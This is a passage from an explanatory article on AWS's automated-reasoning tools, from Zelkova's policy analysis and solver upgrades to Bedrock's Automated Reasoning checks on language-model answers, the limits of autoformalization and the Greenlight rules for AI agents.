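A proof about a policy is out of date as soon as someone edits the policy. Access Analyzer therefore repeats its analysis after every change, and also at regular intervals in case it has missed one. Each analysis can take several queries, as in the example above. By 2022 Zelkova was generating a billion solver queries a day, up from a thousand five years earlier. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) describes the key innovation as having AWS services ask Zelkova the questions so that customers don't have to. Most of the billion queries therefore come from automatic checks, many of them repeated.

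Other published figures differ in scope. A talk titled *Zelkova* by Dunham, leader of the AWS team for provable permissions, gives "100 Million+" queries a day in its title and over a billion in its abstract, both for Zelkova alone. Whalen (2023), in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, also reports more than a billion a day, but includes solvers that AWS uses to check networks, code and hardware. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion daily calls to one solver, cvc5, across several products. The latest figure, from Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026), is "billions of queries daily" for all the Automated Reasoning Group's production services.

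These numbers do not form a growth curve for Zelkova. One question to Zelkova can start four solvers, so a count of solver calls may be several times larger than a count of questions. By any of these counts, the volume is large enough for very rare failures to matter. If one query in a million failed, a billion queries a day would produce a thousand failures a day.

### Timeouts and solver upgrades

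If the solver times out before proving that a bucket is not public, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public. This keeps the analysis sound, but it can lock out legitimate users. If a new version of the solver is too slow to complete a proof that the old version finished in time, the bucket's users in other accounts may lose access even though its owner changed nothing. AWS gives the example of a smart lock that relies on such a check, where a timeout could keep people out of their own home.

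AWS ran into this problem when it tried to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. One attraction of cvc5 was that it could produce proofs. A program can check a "satisfiable" answer by putting the solver's values into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer, which certifies a bucket as safe, has no such values to check, so verifying it requires a proof from the solver. Because Zelkova uses the first answer any of its solvers returns, a bug in one solver could produce a false assurance.

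AWS compared CVC4 with the newer cvc5 on about 15,000 of Zelkova's queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. Rungta attributes the timeouts to a disabled rewrite rule, a rule for simplifying formulas. The cvc5 developers re-enabled it, but many easier queries still took two seconds with cvc5 and one with CVC4. Customers would have noticed the delay, because S3 waits for Zelkova's result whenever someone attaches or changes a policy. AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it.

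Early tests of the next version, cvc5 1.0.0, again found it faster on some queries and slower on others. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on cvc5, says in *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* that a change to the code improves performance 80% of the time and worsens it 20%. Keeping old versions protects customers from the slowdowns, but AWS then has to fix bugs in versions the solver's developers no longer work on. Barnett and colleagues still listed CVC4 among the solvers in 2025.

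To measure how sensitive the solvers were to the way Zelkova writes a formula, AWS made five shuffled copies of each of the same 15,000 queries, reordering the clauses and renaming the variables without changing the meaning. cvc5 solved more queries than CVC4 in the original order, but on the shuffled copies cvc5's times varied much more than CVC4's, and several queries timed out. A harmless-looking edit to Zelkova's translation could therefore lock out a bucket's users, just as a solver upgrade could.

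Proofs make the time limit harder to meet, because a solver has to generate them and another program has to check them. In 2022 AWS asked solver developers for faster proofs and more predictable running times.

### Several policies at once

Everything so far concerns one policy at a time, but AWS often has to consult several. A policy on a bucket may admit a role from another account, while a policy on the role determines what the role may do. Barnett and colleagues use a role called Ace in account 111, which asks to read a file in the bucket Photo in account 222. They consider three cases:

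| Photo's policy | Ace's own policy | Does Photo's policy allow Ace? | Does Ace's policy allow the request? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | no | no | refused |
| none | allows reading Photo | no | yes | refused |
| allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | no | yes | allowed |

The two middle columns show what Zelkova finds when it checks each policy separately. Photo's policy names the account, not the role, so Zelkova finds no permission for Ace. The last two cases have the same pair of answers but different outcomes, so no rule for combining the answers can be right in both. Requiring both policies to allow the request would be especially dangerous in a security audit, because the audit would miss the access in the third case.

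What the separate checks leave out is delegation. By naming account 111, the bucket's owner lets that account's administrator decide which of its users and roles get access. AWS's new tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, represents this by checking Photo's policy twice, with Ace as the principal and then with the account:

own(Ace) ∧ (bucket(Ace) ∨ bucket(111))

Here "own" and "bucket" are Zelkova's formulas for the two policies. In the first case own(Ace) is false, and in the second both parts of the bracket are false. In the third case own(Ace) and bucket(111) are both true, so the tool correctly finds that Ace has access. A matching Deny statement in either policy overrides the result.

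The full model covers more kinds of policies and longer chains of delegation. Barnett and colleagues wrote it in a small language designed so that each line of the model corresponds to a line in the code of AWS's authorization engine. They then tested the model against the engine on about 1,500 cases, which combined the different types of policies and varied whether each one allowed the request, explicitly denied it or didn't match it. The model and the engine agreed every time. The tests did not cover the many ways to write an individual policy, so the result also depends on Zelkova handling single policies correctly.

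The same tests included a third program, which followed AWS's public documentation. Its results differed from the engine's in two kinds of cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. Barnett and colleagues describe one kind, which involves permissions boundaries (policies that set an upper limit on what a user or role can do). The documentation had not fully explained how these boundaries interact with `NotPrincipal`. It now includes a warning not to use `NotPrincipal` in a Deny statement for users or roles that have a boundary.

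The extra policies did not make the analysis much slower. On a million requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. One Amazon security tool had previously used its own code to combine policies before sending them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of its requests, the new analysis gave the same results and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The tool's developers switched anyway, because the new model had passed the tests against the engine and covered more types of policies.

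By 2025 AWS's internal service was handling about two million of these requests a week. Amazon uses it to find everyone who can reach sensitive data such as payment and health records, and to check changes to organisation-wide policies before they take effect. Barnett and colleagues say the next step is tools for customers, including one for auditing who has access to what within a customer's own organisation.

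## From access policies to language-model answers, 2024 to 2026

On 3 December 2024 AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks, which use an SMT solver to test a language model's answers against an organisation's own rules. For example, an airline could use them to stop a chatbot from promising refunds the airline doesn't give. The checks are one of the filters in Guardrails, part of AWS's Bedrock service for running language models. They became generally available in August 2025.

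Some of the people behind Zelkova also worked on the checks. Byron Cook co-wrote the paper that describes them. Rungta, who had reported Zelkova's billion queries a day, describes the checks' models in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) as sets of rules, very different from language models. Like Access Analyzer, the checks are designed so that customers don't have to write specifications. A customer uploads a document that its staff already use, and the system writes the logic from it.

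The main difference from Zelkova is in the translation. An access policy is already in a formal language, so a fixed program can translate it, and the same operator always produces the same formula. A refund policy is in prose, so AWS uses language models to translate it into logic, which is called autoformalization. The models translate the document once, during setup, and then translate each of the chatbot's answers. The solver is as rigorous as in Zelkova, but if a language model mistranslates a rule, the solver's proofs apply to the mistranslated rule instead of the one in the document.

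### Building a policy model

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the system with a park's admission rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
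- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The system splits a document into passages. In each passage, a language model picks out the statements that it can express in logic and writes typed variables and rules for them. Two of the park's rules become:

```
isLowSeason ⇒ admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee
2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount
```

The variables and rules together form the policy model. The model can include arithmetic, which access policies lack, but not the text patterns that were so difficult for Zelkova to analyze.

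The system translates each passage separately, so it can give one concept two names. It therefore merges variables with similar meanings and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. It produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

A customer can vet the policy model in several ways. An automatic check finds unused variables and contradictory rules. People can read the rules in logical notation or in structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, which avoids adding a language model's errors. People can also write test questions with the results they expect.

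The solver can also generate test scenarios from the rules, as AWS demonstrates with a mortgage policy in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The customer says whether each scenario could really happen and, if it could not, can add a note for correcting the rules. This resembles reviewing findings in Access Analyzer.

### Checking an answer

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The system divides this exchange into premises P and a conclusion C:

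```
P:  ageClass = SENIOR ∧ isLowSeason ∧ totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
C:  ¬isEntryAllowed
```

If M is the policy model, two satisfiability checks determine the result, much as they do when Zelkova compares two policies:

| M ∧ P ∧ C | M ∧ P ∧ ¬C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | Valid: the conclusion follows from the rules |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | Invalid: the conclusion contradicts the rules |
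| satisfiable | satisfiable | Satisfiable: the conclusion may be true or false |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | Impossible: the premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |

The chatbot's answer is true if the visitor buys no credits, but false if the visitor buys 15:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
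| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 in cash | $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Using 15 credits reduces the discount but also lowers the total, bringing it just within the budget. No other number works, because 10 credits save too little and 20 would cover more than half of the admission. The result is Satisfiable, and the system returns both scenarios as feedback. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer. Both dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, but neither calculated the total.

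A visitor who asks "Can I visit?" presumably wants to know whether there is any way to get in, and on that reading "No" is wrong. The system doesn't return Invalid, because the translation leaves the number of credits open and the solver can set it to zero. The system's logic also has no quantifiers, the symbols for "for some" and "for every", so it can't directly express the conclusion that no way of paying would work.

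The system has three language models translate each answer to guard against mistranslation. A solver compares the translations, so formulas that look different but mean the same count as agreement. A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting its premises. If two models write "entry not allowed" and the third writes "entry allowed", the first claim scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, a claim that scores below 3/3 gets the result TranslationAmbiguous. Text that doesn't fit the policy model's variables gets NoTranslations, and text that is too long gets TooComplex.

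Zelkova can use the first answer from its solvers because they should differ only in speed. Language models can produce different interpretations of a sentence, so the checks wait for all three models, which takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues tested the checks on ConditionalQA-logic, a dataset they derived from an existing set of questions about policy documents. It contains 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. They ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

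With all three translations required to agree, the checks approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. The paper's "soundness" score is one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

This is a statistic, unlike the logical soundness of Zelkova's analysis. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. The table includes that system and its opposite, with scores calculated from the make-up of the test:

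| Method | Soundness score | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| Checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| Checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| LINC, an earlier system that translates into logic | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
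| Language model as judge, extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| Approve nothing | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% |
| Approve everything | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% |

Precision is the share of approvals that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that a method approves. At the strictest setting, about one approval in 18 was wrong, and the checks did not approve 85% of the correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree prevented 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that a single translation produced, but also 148 of the 317 correct approvals.

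An and colleagues chose this trade-off because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. When the checks withhold approval, the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to a person, which costs less than mistakenly promising a customer a loan at 0% interest.

For someone who has received an approved answer, however, precision matters more, and the checks have only a small lead in precision. The language-model judge with extended reasoning approved 622 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. At that rate, 13 of 179 approvals would be wrong, compared with 10 of the checks' 179. Most of the difference in soundness scores therefore comes from the checks approving fewer answers. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer models might judge better, but they could also improve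 the checks' translations.

AWS's advertising does not make this distinction. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS wrote that such tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". At the general release it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", and in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) it claimed up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In the paper's main test, only the checks' soundness reached 99%. Their accuracy was 42.4%, and they detected 14.9% of the correct responses.

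### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

A policy model that people have vetted should do better. An and colleagues tested this with Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 test cases. The unvetted model approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and two wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. The reviewers held back only about a third of the cases during vetting, so the improvement on unfamiliar questions may be smaller.

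One of the errors they corrected came from an exception. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, then later grants refunds to some of them, including those denied boarding. The language model translated both statements as unconditional rules:

```
didFlightOperate ∧ ¬didPassengerTravel ⇒ ¬isRefundEligible
flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING ⇒ isRefundEligible
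```

A passenger who was denied boarding meets the conditions of both rules, so the result was Impossible. Access policies avoid this problem because Deny always overrides Allow. When rules are written in prose, the reader has to work out which one is the exception.

Other problems were in the policy. Passengers may be refunded for a delay of at least five hours, but the policy is unclear about whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Someone at the airline has to decide, because no translation method can settle that question.

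Feedback from the checks can also help a language model revise its answers. An and colleagues tested this on vetted policies from six businesses, and the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The feedback worked best on Invalid and Satisfiable answers and less well on ambiguous translations, where the policy model itself often needed correcting.

These percentages count answers that the checks approved, so they don't show that the answers were right. In a similar experiment on ConditionalQA-logic, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds. About a tenth of all the final answers passed the checks but were rejected by a language-model judge, which may have been wrong in some of these cases. On 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the checks approved only one revised answer, while the four other methods approved between nine and all 14.

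### Mistranslations that a solver cannot see

A wrong translation can still produce the expected solver verdict. If a language model translates "older than 65" as age < 65 instead of age > 65, the verdict doesn't reveal the error, because both formulas are satisfiable. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study this kind of failure in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. Four of them also co-wrote the paper on Automated Reasoning checks.

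Singh and colleagues collected 950 translations of 197 problems, and 260 of the translations had the right verdict but the wrong meaning. They measured how often a method scored a correct translation above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. A method that uses only the verdict scores exactly 0.5, since the verdicts are the same. Voting among five samples scored 0.863, and a language model they trained to recognise faulty translations scored 0.961.

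The checks are better protected against errors than a verdict-only method because they compare the meaning of three translations. But they can't detect an error that all three models make, or one already in the policy model. The trained verifier learned from reference translations, which may also misrepresent the prose.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor who works on cvc5, developed another test, which needs no reference. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, a language model translates a rule into logic, back into prose, and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it.

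A test of this approach used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repairs, 45% to 66% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. With the best combination of models, repairs raised the pass rate to about 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

A mistranslated rule can still pass. If the first translation of the park's rules omitted the 25% cap on discounts, the prose version and the second formula would omit it too, so the two formulas would match. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with their prose reconstructions, and found that the meaning had changed in about 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. That model makes mistakes too, but the gap suggests that passing is only weak evidence of a correct translation. In the comparison by Singh and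 colleagues, a round-trip method scored 0.578, barely above chance.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a method being developed at AWS that aims to produce translations that err only by being too strict. Its example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several readings, and a solver orders them by strictness, much as Zelkova orders policies. One reading requires certificates from both sides and a signed token for payments, a looser one requires only the certificates, and the loosest accepts any valid credentials.

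The method starts with a strict reading that satisfies the rule and moves towards looser ones. At each step, a language model checks whether the extra cases that the looser reading admits would still satisfy the rule. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts those cases. If it wrongly rejects them, the search stops early and the result is stricter than necessary.

Experts judged the chosen translation safe in all 20 test cases, while a majority vote among translations was unsafe in five. On another 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber inspected only the results a language model had flagged as suspect. They found three that were too permissive, and there may be more among the unflagged results. Their proof that the method is safe assumes that the language model never wrongly answers yes.

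In June 2026 AWS added two tools for improving policy models, described in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One changes the policy model until it passes the customer's tests. The other rewrites descriptions of variables and types that often lead to ambiguous translations. Both should reduce vetting time, but the first depends on the tests, so a model that mishandles denied boarding can still pass if no test mentions it.

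### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. In February 2026 Cook told Werner Vogels, in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*, that a lack of trust often keeps companies from using agents. He gave the example of proving that a bank's agents never pass information between its consumer and investment divisions. Cook proposed specifying limits on what agents may do, enforcing them, and then reasoning about what the agents could do together. He also called "getting autoformalization right" one of the biggest challenges.

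AWS had already moved towards enforcement in 2025, when it announced controls that run outside an agent's own code and block its unauthorised actions (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). On 1 December 2026 it previewed Greenlight. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight as a service for turning guidelines into rules that agents can't break. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, named Access Analyzer and Block Public Access as earlier uses of the same kind of reasoning.

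In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports Garman's argument for Greenlight, which is that small errors accumulate. An agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures and security standards, infers others from its agents' past actions, and translates them into logic. It then checks the agents' actions against these rules. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

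This approach may suit agents better than chatbots. An agent often acts through a software call with named fields, much like a request to AWS, so the call doesn't have to be translated from prose, though the rules still do. Garman's claim that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" can be true only of the formal rules. A language model could still misread a company's procedures while drafting the rules, and Greenlight would then enforce the wrong rule every time.
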